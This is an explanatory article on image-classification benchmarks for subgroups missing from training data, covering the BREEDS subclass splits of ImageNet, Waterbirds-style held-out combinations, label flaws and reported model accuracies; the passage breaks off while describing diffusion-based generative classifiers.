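# Benchmarks of subpopulations absent from training: unseen subclasses and held-out attribute combinations

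## What it means for a group to be absent from training

Benchmarks of absent subpopulations test whether a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into fixed classes, still works on kinds of input that were missing from its training data. For example, a model might learn the class "dog" from photographs of only poodles and terriers, then be tested on a Dalmatian. The correct label is "dog", which the model already uses, but none of the dogs in its training images looked like this one. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this example to introduce a family of benchmarks that withhold from training whole subclasses of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

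Such gaps are hard to avoid in practice. Santurkar and colleagues mention self-driving cars in weather that the training data lacks. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, point out that historical medical datasets may contain no patients with a certain disease from a certain demographic group, because inclusion criteria were restrictive or clinical practice has since changed. A hospital that applies a model trained on such data to a broader population will use it on kinds of patients missing from the training data.

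### Classes, attributes and groups

The *class* is what the model must predict. An *attribute* is a labelled property of the input, such as the background of a photograph or the style of a drawing. A *group*, or subpopulation, is a set of examples that share either a subclass (all Dalmatians) or a class and one or more attributes (all waterbirds on land).

The waterbirds come from the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on photographed backgrounds. Its two classes, waterbird and landbird, and two backgrounds, water and land, make four groups. They matched the background to the bird most of the time, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

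The ordinary way to train on such data is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Every image has the same weight in this average, so the waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of it. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

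For this reason researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the test group where the model does worst. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues (2019), a standard image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% on its worst group. Later methods closed much of that gap. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods without attribute labels, and the best reached 89.0% on the worst group. However, all of these models were trained with the 56 images.

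### A small share and a share of zero

The difference between few examples and none is easiest to state if one writes the training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of inputs and labels within group $g$. Then

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g,$$

where the shares $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one, and likewise the shares $\beta_g$. The notation is that of Yang and colleagues. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, use the same form with other letters.

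A group is *rare* if $\alpha_g$ is small but positive. It is *absent* if $\alpha_g = 0$ while $\beta_g > 0$.

The mixture formula assumes that $P_g$ is the same in training and at test. A waterbird on land has to look the same in both, and only its frequency may change. This is close to true by construction when a benchmark's builders split a single dataset in two, but it is more doubtful in the field. Ying and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of two hospitals, where they expect images of a given disease in a given demographic group to look alike. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, point out that hospitals may use different equipment, which changes the staining of their cell images. Both can be right, depending on the kind of image, so anyone using the formula has to check whether the assumption holds for their data.

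A group absent from training differs from a rare one in at least two ways. Collecting more data from the same source will eventually turn up examples of a rare group, but never of an absent one. Holding out part of the training data for validation also can't show how well the model does on an absent group. Accuracy on the training distribution equals $\sum_g \alpha_g \text{Acc}_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is group $g$'s share of that distribution and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on the group, so the term for an absent group is zero. In practice, the difference between rarity and absence can be small, since a group with a single training photograph is hardly better off than a group with none. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen attribute values as a special case of values with little data.

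The mathematics of distribution shift also treats absent groups differently from rare ones. The *support* of a distribution is the set of groups or inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, separate shifts within the training support, which they call "reweighted", from shifts that leave it. Within the support, rigorous guarantees exist as long as the ratio of test to training density is bounded. For waterbirds on land, the ratio is about 21 if each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the test data. For an absent group, there is no finite ratio, and a neural network's predictions can be arbitrarily poor unless one adds knowledge about the problem. Training for the worst case among the known groups does not solve this. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that such training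 gives no direct control over a group left out of the objective.

Benchmark builders can create absent groups by removing rare ones from the training set. Yang and colleagues did this with NICO++, a dataset of 60 classes in six contexts such as "grass" and "water". They removed every pair of class and context with fewer than 75 images from training and kept those images for validation and testing. The models were not trained on these groups, but the validation images could still influence which model the researchers selected. This makes the test somewhat easier than one in which the group first appears at the final evaluation.

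### A new value or a new combination

A group can be absent from the training data because one of its attribute values never appears there, or because all of its values appear but never together.

The Dalmatian is a *new value*: no training image of any class carries that subclass. Wiles and colleagues give the condition for an attribute $a$ and a value $v$ as

$$p_{\text{train}}(a = v) = 0, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a = v) > 0,$$

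and they add that training must contain more than one other value. A model that must recognize shapes, for instance, might train on green and blue ones and then receive red ones. With two colours in the training data it has at least some chance to learn that colour does not affect the answer.

A *new combination* is easiest to see in Waterbirds with one group removed. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use this version as their running example:

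| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | in training | **no training images, present at test** |
| **Landbird** | in training | in training |

The training set contains waterbirds and land backgrounds, but no waterbirds on land. The ordinary training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land, which contradict the rule that a land background means a landbird. With those images removed, a model could apply the rule to every land image in training without error.

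Mahajan and colleagues call this a *compositional shift* and define it as follows. Write $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$ for the joint setting of the class and the attributes, here the pair of bird and background. Let $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ be the set of combinations that occur in training, and $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ the set that occur at test. Let $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ be the set of all combinations one can form from values that each occur somewhere in training. A compositional shift then requires that

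- inputs with a given combination $z$ in $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ have the same distribution in training and at test;
- $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \not\subset \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ but $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \subset \mathcal{Z}^{\times}$.

In the grid, $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ has three members, while $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ and $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ both have all four. Correct prediction on the new combinations is *compositional generalization*.

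The definition does not depend on which cell is empty. Ying and colleagues assume that waterbirds on water are missing and note that their derivation would work equally well for any other cell. The choice can matter a good deal for the data, though. In the standard training set, dropping waterbirds on land removes only 56 images, whereas dropping waterbirds on water leaves those 56 as the only waterbirds.

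Other papers make the same distinction under different names. Netanyahu and colleagues call a new combination "out-of-combination" and treat it as a special case of "out-of-support". *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) has "composition" splits, where every value occurs in training but some combinations do not, and "interpolation" and "extrapolation" splits, where the test values are new. The idea also extends beyond classification. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) is about predicting numerical outcomes when each training sample has only one active factor and the test samples have several, such as predicting the effect of a drug mixture from data on single drugs.

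Netanyahu and colleagues note that, without additional assumptions, a new combination may be just as hard for a model as a new value, even though all the parts appeared in training. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, proved a related impossibility result for scenes made up of varying objects and relations. A new combination does, however, allow for useful assumptions. If the parts contribute to the image in some regular way, three cells of the grid may determine the fourth.

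Whether a group counts as a new value or a new combination also depends on how one describes the data. The Dalmatian counts as a new value because *BREEDS* uses the breed as the group label. Described by coat pattern, ear shape and size, the same dog might be a new combination of values that did appear in training, some of them in other animals. A grid of superclasses and breeds would not be useful, because each breed belongs to only one superclass. In the benchmarks, the labels determine which case applies, but a network may not represent the images in the same terms.

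### New classes and new domains

Both cases differ from *zero-shot learning*, in which the classes themselves are new. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual set-up, in which the training and test classes are disjoint and the model needs side information about the new classes, such as a list of their visual attributes, to connect them to the old ones. In the "generalized" variant, test images may come from old or new classes. The Dalmatian problem needs no side information because the answer, "dog", was already a training label.

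A closer relative is *compositional zero-shot learning*, where the model must name an attribute and an object together. *FlowComposer* (2026) defines the possible labels as all pairs of a known attribute and a known object, only some of which appear in training. The missing data have the same pattern as the empty Waterbirds cell, but a compositional zero-shot model has to produce a label it has never had an example of, while the Waterbirds model only has to answer "waterbird".

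The distinction between an absent group and a wholly new domain is less clear. Koh and colleagues use the term *domain generalization* when the training and test data come from disjoint sets of domains, for instance tissue slides from some hospitals in training and from a different hospital at test. A new combination is clearly different, since each hospital and each diagnosis would have occurred in training and only one pairing would be missing. An unseen subclass is harder to separate from a new domain, because a new hospital is, by the condition of Wiles and colleagues, an unseen value of the attribute "hospital". In practice, the two differ in how much changes at once. A new hospital's equipment and staining can affect every image of every class, whereas the Dalmatian photograph comes from the same collection as the poodles and only the breed is meant to change.

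Santurkar and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for tests on groups that are absent from training, but Koh and colleagues reserve the term for cases where every test domain occurred in training and only the proportions differ. The *BREEDS* tasks would not qualify under the second definition.

### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues offer a classification that later comparisons of training methods can build on. They split each input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which represent the class, and attributes $a$, which are not specific to it. They then distinguish four basic shifts, which can occur together:

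- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute goes with a class in training but not at test, as water goes with waterbirds.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training but equally common at test.
- *Class imbalance*: some classes are much rarer than others in training but equally common at test.
- *Attribute generalization*: some attribute values have no training data at all but do occur at test.

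The standard Waterbirds training set shows the first three together and not attribute generalization, since its smallest group has 56 images. The formal condition for attribute generalization is

$$p_{\text{train}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0 \ \text{ for all } a \in \mathbb{A}^{\text{unseen}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}}(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) > 0 \ \text{ for all } a \in \mathbb{A},$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all attribute values and $\mathbb{A}^{\text{unseen}}$ the part of it missing from training.

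Because the probability is conditional on the class $y$, it is zero both for a value that never appears in training and for one that appears only with other classes. Land backgrounds are common in the training half of the grid above, but their probability given a waterbird is zero. The condition of Wiles and colleagues instead uses the overall probability of the value, so it covers the unseen subclass but not the empty cell, which in their scheme would look like an extreme spurious correlation.

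So "attribute generalization" covers both new values and new combinations, and Yang and colleagues apply the label to three of their twelve datasets. NICO++ lacks certain pairs of class and context in training. Living17, from *BREEDS*, has unseen subclasses. ImageNetBG tests ImageNet classes on backgrounds that did not occur in training. A method that helped only with new combinations could improve results only on NICO++, and an average over the three datasets would hide most of the gain.

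## How BREEDS withholds subclasses of ImageNet

Withholding a group from training requires knowing which images belong to it, but most datasets record only the class of each image. Santurkar and colleagues therefore merged related ImageNet classes into broader superclasses. The model must predict the superclass, and the original class labels identify the groups within it. This required no new photographs or labelling.

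### From classes to a source and a target

Given a hierarchy with the ImageNet classes at the bottom, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a level of the hierarchy. Each node at that level is a possible superclass, and the ImageNet classes below it are its subclasses.
2. Drop the superclasses with too few subclasses, and draw the same number of subclasses at random from each of the others.
3. Split the subclasses of each superclass at random into two equal halves, the source and the target.
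4. Train a model to predict the superclass from source images, then test it on target images.

BREEDS keeps ImageNet's split into training and validation images. A model learns from the training images of the source subclasses. Its *source accuracy* is its accuracy on the validation images of those subclasses, and its *target accuracy* is its accuracy on those of the target subclasses.

In the mixture notation of the previous section, a task with $K$ superclasses and $N$ subclasses in each has $KN/2$ target groups, each with $\alpha_g = 0$ and $\beta_g = 2/(KN)$. Every source group has $\beta_g = 0$, so the target test contains only groups absent from training. In Waterbirds with one cell removed, by contrast, three of the four test groups appear in training, so average accuracy can be high even if the model fails on the fourth.

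Hendrycks and Dietterich built a similar test by hand in 2019 from ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000, but those classes are no longer public. The BREEDS procedure runs automatically once a hierarchy exists. Santurkar and colleagues add that one could split other datasets by attribute in the same way, such as the CelebA face photographs by facial features.

Anyone can generate further tasks with the accompanying software library, robustness. Its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, lists the settings, which include the level, the number of subclasses and the branch of the hierarchy. In the guide's sample code, the line that should load the target images calls the source dataset instead, so a user who copied it would test on the training subclasses and see no drop in accuracy.

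### Repairing WordNet

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Santurkar and colleagues found that they could not use this hierarchy unmodified. Some of its nodes are abstract and group things that look nothing alike, such as "umbrella" and "roof" under "covering". Its depth is also uneven, with a branch under "dog" 25 times as large as the one under "cat", so a node's depth is a poor guide to how specific it is. A node can also have several parents, which puts the same images in two superclasses.

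The superclasses that Huh, Agrawal and Efros formed in 2016 by automatically clustering WordNet have all of these faults. One superclass, "organism", includes the whole animal kingdom, while another, "produce", is much narrower. "Covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand, following two rules. Nodes should group things that look alike, and nodes of similar specificity should be at the same distance from the root. They used four operations:

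- *Collapse node*: remove a node and connect its parents directly to its children. This takes out a needless level.
- *Insert node above*: add a dummy parent, which pushes a node one level further from the root.
- *Delete node*: remove a node together with all its connections. This was for abstract nodes such as "covering".
- *Add edge*: connect a node to a parent. This finds a new place for the children of a deleted node.

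In the Entity-13 task, umbrellas are accessories and tile roofs are man-made structures. The edited hierarchy puts "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower". The researchers left out a few ImageNet classes that fitted nowhere. Every node in the hierarchy has a single parent, so no ImageNet class falls under two superclasses of the same task.

### The four tasks

Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks from this hierarchy. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

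| Task | Part of the hierarchy | Level | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Example superclasses | Target test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 3 | 13 | 20 | mammal, garment | 6,500 |
| Entity-30 | everything | 4 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore | 6,000 |
| Living-17 | living things | 5 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear | 1,700 |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things | 5 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball | 2,600 |

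The last column follows from ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. Living-17 has the fewest images, so its results are noisier. The 95% confidence interval for a typical target accuracy is about ±2.3 points on Living-17 and ±1.2 points on Entity-13.

The superclasses get narrower from Entity-13 to Living-17, which should make the withheld subclasses more similar to the ones in training. But the number of source subclasses per superclass also falls, from ten to two, so the model has less variety to learn from. Comparing scores across the tasks cannot separate these two effects.

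Four rows of Living-17 show what a model has to do:

| Superclass | Source (training) | Target (test) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| fox | Arctic fox, grey fox | kit fox, red fox |
| wolf | red wolf, coyote | timber wolf, white wolf |
| bear | sloth bear, American black bear | ice bear, brown bear |

Here, a model learns the class "dog" from bloodhounds, which are large hounds with hanging ears, and Pekinese, which are small, long-haired and flat-faced. It is then tested on 50 photographs of the Great Pyrenees, a big white mountain dog, and 50 of the papillon, a small dog with large upright ears. The right answer for all 100 is "dog", and the 16 wrong answers include "wolf" and "fox".

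The rule the model learns must cover both source breeds and exclude coyotes and grey foxes. It must also cover the papillon despite its upright ears, which no training breed has but both training foxes do. Two source breeds are also the minimum under the condition of Wiles and colleagues.

### Easier and harder splits

The difficulty of a task depends on how the subclasses are split between training and target. In Entity-13, the random split put lizards, snakes and turtles in both halves of "reptile", so most target reptiles have a close relative in training. If all the snakes had been in the target half, the superclass would have been much harder.

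Santurkar and colleagues also made such splits on purpose. The source and target subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy in a "good" split and are far apart in a "bad" one. On Entity-13 and Entity-30, the choice of split hardly affected source accuracy, but target accuracy was considerably lower with the bad split than with the others.

This is evidence that distance in the edited hierarchy reflects differences that affect the models, even though the hierarchy was originally based on word meanings. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) uses semantic distance to grade new concepts instead of new subclasses. It ranks the concepts of the full ImageNet by their distance from the standard 1,000 and forms five levels of 1,000 concepts each.

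Most of the BREEDS experiments use the random split, which assigns subclasses to source and target by chance. Santurkar and colleagues therefore expect the two halves to be about equally difficult, which is true on average over many draws. But the published lists fix a single draw, and with only two subclasses on each side, one half can easily be harder than the other.

### The human check

A learner can be expected to classify the target images correctly only if the source images make clear what each superclass is. To check whether they do, Santurkar and colleagues hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Each annotator saw two sets of 20 images, each from the source half of one superclass, without the superclass's name, and sorted 12 target images into the two sets. Each superclass was paired with three randomly chosen others, and three annotators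 did each task and were paid $0.15 each.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with new source images in place of target images, and again with the WordNet superclasses of Huh and colleagues. In all four tasks, annotators were only slightly less accurate on target images than on source images. They were also more accurate with the edited hierarchy than with the WordNet superclasses, even on source images.

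The comparison with WordNet is good evidence that the editing worked. The small drop is harder to interpret, because people who aren't shown the word "dog" still know what dogs look like. Someone who sees 20 pictures of bloodhounds and Pekinese will think of dogs, and has probably seen big white ones before. The Great Pyrenees is therefore not an absent group for that person, and it may not be for a model pretrained on other photographs. The check shows that the target answers make sense to people, but not that anyone could work them out from the source images alone.

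Sorting images into two sets is also easier than choosing among 17 answers. Three superclasses picked at random to pair with "dog" will include neither "wolf" nor "fox" about 65% of the time, and a dog is easy to tell from, say, a butterfly. To allow for this when comparing models with people, Santurkar and colleagues also scored the models on pairs of superclasses.

### Whether only the group changes

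Santurkar and colleagues argue that BREEDS describes the shift exactly. Both halves come from ImageNet, so outside factors, such as a different way of collecting photographs, should have little effect. This is an advantage over training on one dataset and testing on another. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that ImageNet's builders collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. But this delay affects source and target accuracy alike, since both are measured on validation images.

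The argument still assumes that each ImageNet class is a distinct group and belongs in its superclass. The published lists contain exceptions to both:

| Task and superclass | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-living-26, digital computer | laptop, desktop computer | notebook, hand-held computer |
| Entity-30, footwear | clog, Loafer, maillot, running shoe | sandal, knee pad, cowboy boot, Christmas stocking |
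| Entity-30, fruit | strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit, Granny Smith | buckeye, corn, ear, acorn |
| Entity-30, carnivore | black-footed ferret, basenji, Bedlington terrier, Italian greyhound | Boston bull, Shih-Tzu, otterhound, flat-coated retriever |

Some withheld subclasses are near-duplicates of subclasses in the training set. One such pair is "laptop" and "notebook", under "digital computer". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), which relabelled the validation set, lists the two among ImageNet's essentially duplicate classes. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, on the "laptop" training images, it classified 44.6% of them as notebooks and only 35.8% as laptops. Half of the "digital computer" target images therefore show something the training set covers well. Entity-13 has a similar pair under "produce", with "corn"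 in the source and "ear" in the target.

A group can also appear in the training images without being in the training labels. In Entity-30, "computer keyboard" is a source subclass of "electronic equipment" and "monitor" is a target subclass, but the two are often in the same photograph. Beyer and colleagues found a monitor in 87% of the images labelled "desktop computer" and a keyboard in 78%. A model trained on keyboards has probably seen many monitors in images with the correct superclass label.

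Other rows include subclasses that don't fit their superclass, which makes the test harder for reasons unrelated to absent groups. A knee pad is not footwear in any ordinary sense, and neither is a maillot, which is a swimsuit or a dancer's tights. A model that had learned what shoes look like should get the knee pad wrong. In Entity-13 the maillot is an accessory, while the bikini is a garment. Non-living-26 includes squash, which is a plant. The "fruit" row is defensible as botany, but the first editing rule was to group by appearance, and acorns don't look like strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit or apples.

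Some of the subclasses that BREEDS withholds are more novel than others. Kisel and colleagues note that dog breeds make up more than 10% of ImageNet. Editing the hierarchy did not change this, so the eight "carnivores" of Entity-30 are seven dogs and a ferret. Among the mammals of Entity-13, three of the ten source subclasses and six of the ten target subclasses are dogs. The test counts a beagle and an armadillo equally as absent groups, although the beagle is a new breed of a familiar animal and the armadillo is a new animal altogether.

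**Wrong labels.** Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's annotators confirmed or rejected one proposed label at a time without knowing the other classes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, had experts check all 13,450 validation images of wild animals and found 12.3% mislabelled. Four of the ten classes with the highest error rates are in Living-17: rock crab (96%), kit fox (92%), night snake (82%) and mud turtle (62%).

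A labelling error matters less for target accuracy when the image still belongs to the right superclass. The wrong "kit fox" images show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox, so "fox" is still the right answer. Similarly, Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" validation images, which are in the target half of "boat" in Non-living-26, all show kayaks, which are also boats. The errors are a bigger problem for the claim that the target subclasses are absent from training, because some of the young foxes could be grey or Arctic foxes, which are both in the training set.

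The errors in "tiger cat" are worse because they cross the boundary of the superclass. "Tiger cat" is one of the two source subclasses of "domestic cat" in Living-17, and OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of its training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues take as an estimate of the true share. If that estimate is right, about 12% of the "domestic cat" images a model trains on show tigers.

Even with perfect labels, a change of subclass can bring other changes, such as a different background. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the images of five kinds of fish, mostly because anglers were holding up their catch. In Entity-30, the draw happened to balance these settings across the two halves of "bony fish", with coho and tench in the source half and sturgeon and gar in the target half.

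The bears of Living-17 may be less balanced. If the photographs follow the animals' habitats, polar bears ("ice bear" in the list) will often be on snow, and black bears and sloth bears rarely will. The polar bear would then be a new combination of class and background as well as a new subclass. The source animal most likely to be on snow is the Arctic fox, so a model could learn that white fur on a white background means "fox" and misclassify polar bears for the same reason that a Waterbirds model misclassifies waterbirds on land.

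These faults are too small to account for the main BREEDS result, in which the standard models of 2020 lost around 30 points or more of accuracy on the target subclasses. Each subclass makes up 1.9% of the target images in Non-living-26 and 0.8% in Entity-30, so mislabelling one entirely could change the task's target accuracy by at most that much. However, a few bad subclasses could produce a gap of one or two points between two training methods. Scores for single superclasses are the least reliable, because one subclass can supply half the test images, as "notebook" does for "digital computer".

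## How models do on the withheld subclasses

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on the source half of each BREEDS task: AlexNet, VGG-11, three sizes of ResNet, and DenseNet-121. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the others were standard designs in 2020. All of them started from random weights and trained with ERM, so everything they learned came from the source images. The appendix gives exact accuracies (in %) for the ResNets, two of which are shown here:

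| Task | ResNet-18, source | ResNet-18, target | ResNet-50, source | ResNet-50, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 90.9 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 62.5 |
| Entity-30 | 87.9 | 50.0 | 89.3 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | 92.0 | 58.2 | 92.4 | 58.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 88.1 | 41.8 |

The fall in accuracy ranges from 29 points on Entity-13 to 46 on Non-living-26, and it exceeds 30 points in most cases across the six networks. The models still do far better than chance, which is 8% on Entity-13 and 4% on Non-living-26. Accuracy on source images is fairly uniform across superclasses, but the fall on target images varies widely between superclasses.

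Networks with higher source accuracy tended to keep a larger share of it on the target. The newer networks lost a smaller fraction of their accuracy than AlexNet did. The trend is hard to see among the ResNets because their source accuracies are so close.

Newer designs also lose much of their accuracy on withheld subclasses. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained five networks from scratch on Living-17 and Non-living-26. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, a modernized convolutional network, fell from 89.4% on the source subclasses to 57.3% on the withheld ones in Living-17, and from 80.9% to 42.9% in Non-living-26. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell from 79.8% to 42.5% in Living-17 and from 63.2% to 30.3% in Non-living-26. The transformer had the lowest source accuracy of the five and also kept the smallest share of it, which fits the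 trend from 2020.

Santurkar and colleagues also compared their best model, DenseNet-121, with the annotators from the human check. To give both the same two-way task, they took the model's answer to be whichever of the two superclasses it gave the higher probability. The model was much more accurate than the annotators on source images but less accurate on target images. Wrong labels and odd subclasses such as the knee pad affect people and models alike, so they probably don't explain why the model fell behind on target images. The annotators' prior knowledge might explain it, since the model had only its source images, about 2,600 per superclass in Living-17.

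### Retraining the last layer

An image network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. Low target accuracy could come from poor features or from a last layer that combines good features badly. To find out which, Santurkar and colleagues kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only the last layer on labelled training images of the target subclasses. For ResNet-50, target accuracy changed as follows:

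| Task | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% |
| Living-17 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% |

Much of the loss therefore comes from the last layer. Features learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese are good enough to tell most papillons from foxes, but the last-layer weights learned from the source breeds don't suit the new ones. Retraining also removed most of the difference in target accuracy between the deliberately easy and hard splits.

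However, networks trained from start to finish on the target subclasses did better than the retrained ones, so some useful features were missing.

Retraining the last layer can diagnose the problem but not solve it, because it uses target labels and the group is then no longer absent from training. In Living-17, the new last layer trains on about 44,000 labelled target images. With that much data, it would probably do fairly well on any decent image features, so the recovery is weak evidence that the network had learned a general concept of "dog". The researchers also chose the learning rate by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the retrained scores.

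### Relative accuracy and robustness training

Some training methods lower source accuracy, which makes raw target scores hard to compare. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used *relative accuracy*:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{target accuracy}}{\text{source accuracy}}.$$

A high value is only useful alongside a high source accuracy, since a model that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of 100%.

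They tested four methods developed for other kinds of image change. *Adversarial training* alters each training image slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's loss. *Random erasing* covers a random block of the image, and *Gaussian noise* adds random values to the pixels. *Stylized training* uses repainted images that keep the shapes of objects but not their textures. Each method makes some features less useful during training and so pushes the model towards others, which might work better on new subclasses.

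The results for ResNet-18 on two of the tasks, in %, were:

| Training | Living-17 source | Living-17 target | Living-17 relative | Entity-13 source | Entity-13 target | Entity-13 relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 90.9 | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| Random erasing | 93.1 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Adversarial (weaker setting) | 90.4 | 55.8 | 61.7 | 89.2 | 61.1 | 68.5 |
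| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 77.0 | 47.9 | 62.2 |
| Stylized | 79.2 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 76.9 | 50.2 | 65.3 |

None of the methods helps much. Across all the ResNet results in the appendix, the largest gain in relative accuracy is 1.9 points, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Entity-13. The gains are also inconsistent. Random erasing raised relative accuracy on Entity-13 by 1.3 points with ResNet-18 but lowered it by 0.8 points with ResNet-34. Differences of this size are close to the margin of error.

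Santurkar and colleagues take the poor results of stylized training as a sign that texture matters for these tasks. The stylized models may also have done poorly because they were weaker overall. Their source accuracy was about 13 points lower, and relative accuracy tends to fall with source accuracy even under standard training.

Adversarial training looked somewhat better after retraining the last layer on target data, but only for the larger network. On Non-living-26, the weaker setting raised ResNet-50's retrained accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8% and lowered ResNet-18's from 73.5% to 72.4%.

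### Adding the class hierarchy

Most of the later methods that did better used more information. One source is the hierarchy above the superclasses, which is available without any target images. A network that learns that dogs are carnivores and mammals might rely less on the details of the two breeds in its training set.

Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, gave a ResNet-18 a separate output for each level of the hierarchy. An image of a bloodhound trains the "carnivore" output only if the network has already classified it correctly as a mammal, and the "dog" output only if both earlier answers are right. Target accuracy rose from 57.0% to 60.5% on Living-17, but only from 42.1% to 42.9% on Non-living-26 and from 49.6% to 50.3% on Entity-30. An older method that used the same hierarchy without the conditional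 step reached 58.8% on Living-17, so about half of the gain on Living-17 depends on that step.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how bad the mistakes were, by counting the steps in the hierarchy between the predicted and the true class and averaging over all test images. Calling a dog a wolf adds fewer steps than calling it a crab, and a correct answer adds none. This average fell by about 11% on Living-17, but the number of wrong answers fell by 8%, which alone would lower the average by 8%, so the mistakes themselves became only slightly milder.

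Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport*, used the labels of the source subclasses as well. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for arranging its features like the hierarchy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \lambda \, \text{corr}\big(t(u,v),\, \rho(u,v)\big).$$

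Here $t(u,v)$ is the distance between subclasses $u$ and $v$ in the hierarchy, $\rho(u,v)$ is the distance between their features, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the term. The correlation is taken over all pairs of subclasses. They measured $\rho$ by how far one subclass's feature vectors must move to match the other's, because the average vector can misrepresent a subclass whose images form several clusters.

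Target accuracy, averaged over the four BREEDS tasks, rose from 82.4% to at most 83.5%, a small gain over Zeng and colleagues' own baseline. These scores are not comparable with those from 2020 because Zeng and colleagues trained and scored their models differently. The features changed much more than the accuracy did. In a retrieval test, which ranks images by how close they are to the average features of each superclass, the target score rose from 66.5 to as much as 79.7, so the target images lay closer to the right superclass.

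### Generative classifiers

It is also possible to change what the model learns from the same source images. A standard classifier estimates the probability of each class $y$ given the image $x$. A *generative classifier* models what images of each class look like, and then uses Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y),$$

to find the class that best accounts for the image.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, did this with diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. During training, a diffusion model receives an image with random noise added, along with the image's class, and learns to predict the noise. Classifying a new image takes three steps:

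1. Add random noise $\epsilon$ to the image $x$, which gives a noisy image $x_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise.
2. Run the model on $x_t$ once for each class $y$, and measure how far its prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$ is from the true noise.
3. Repeat this with many samples of noise and pick the class with the lowest average error.

If all classes are equally common, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t} \, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2 .$$

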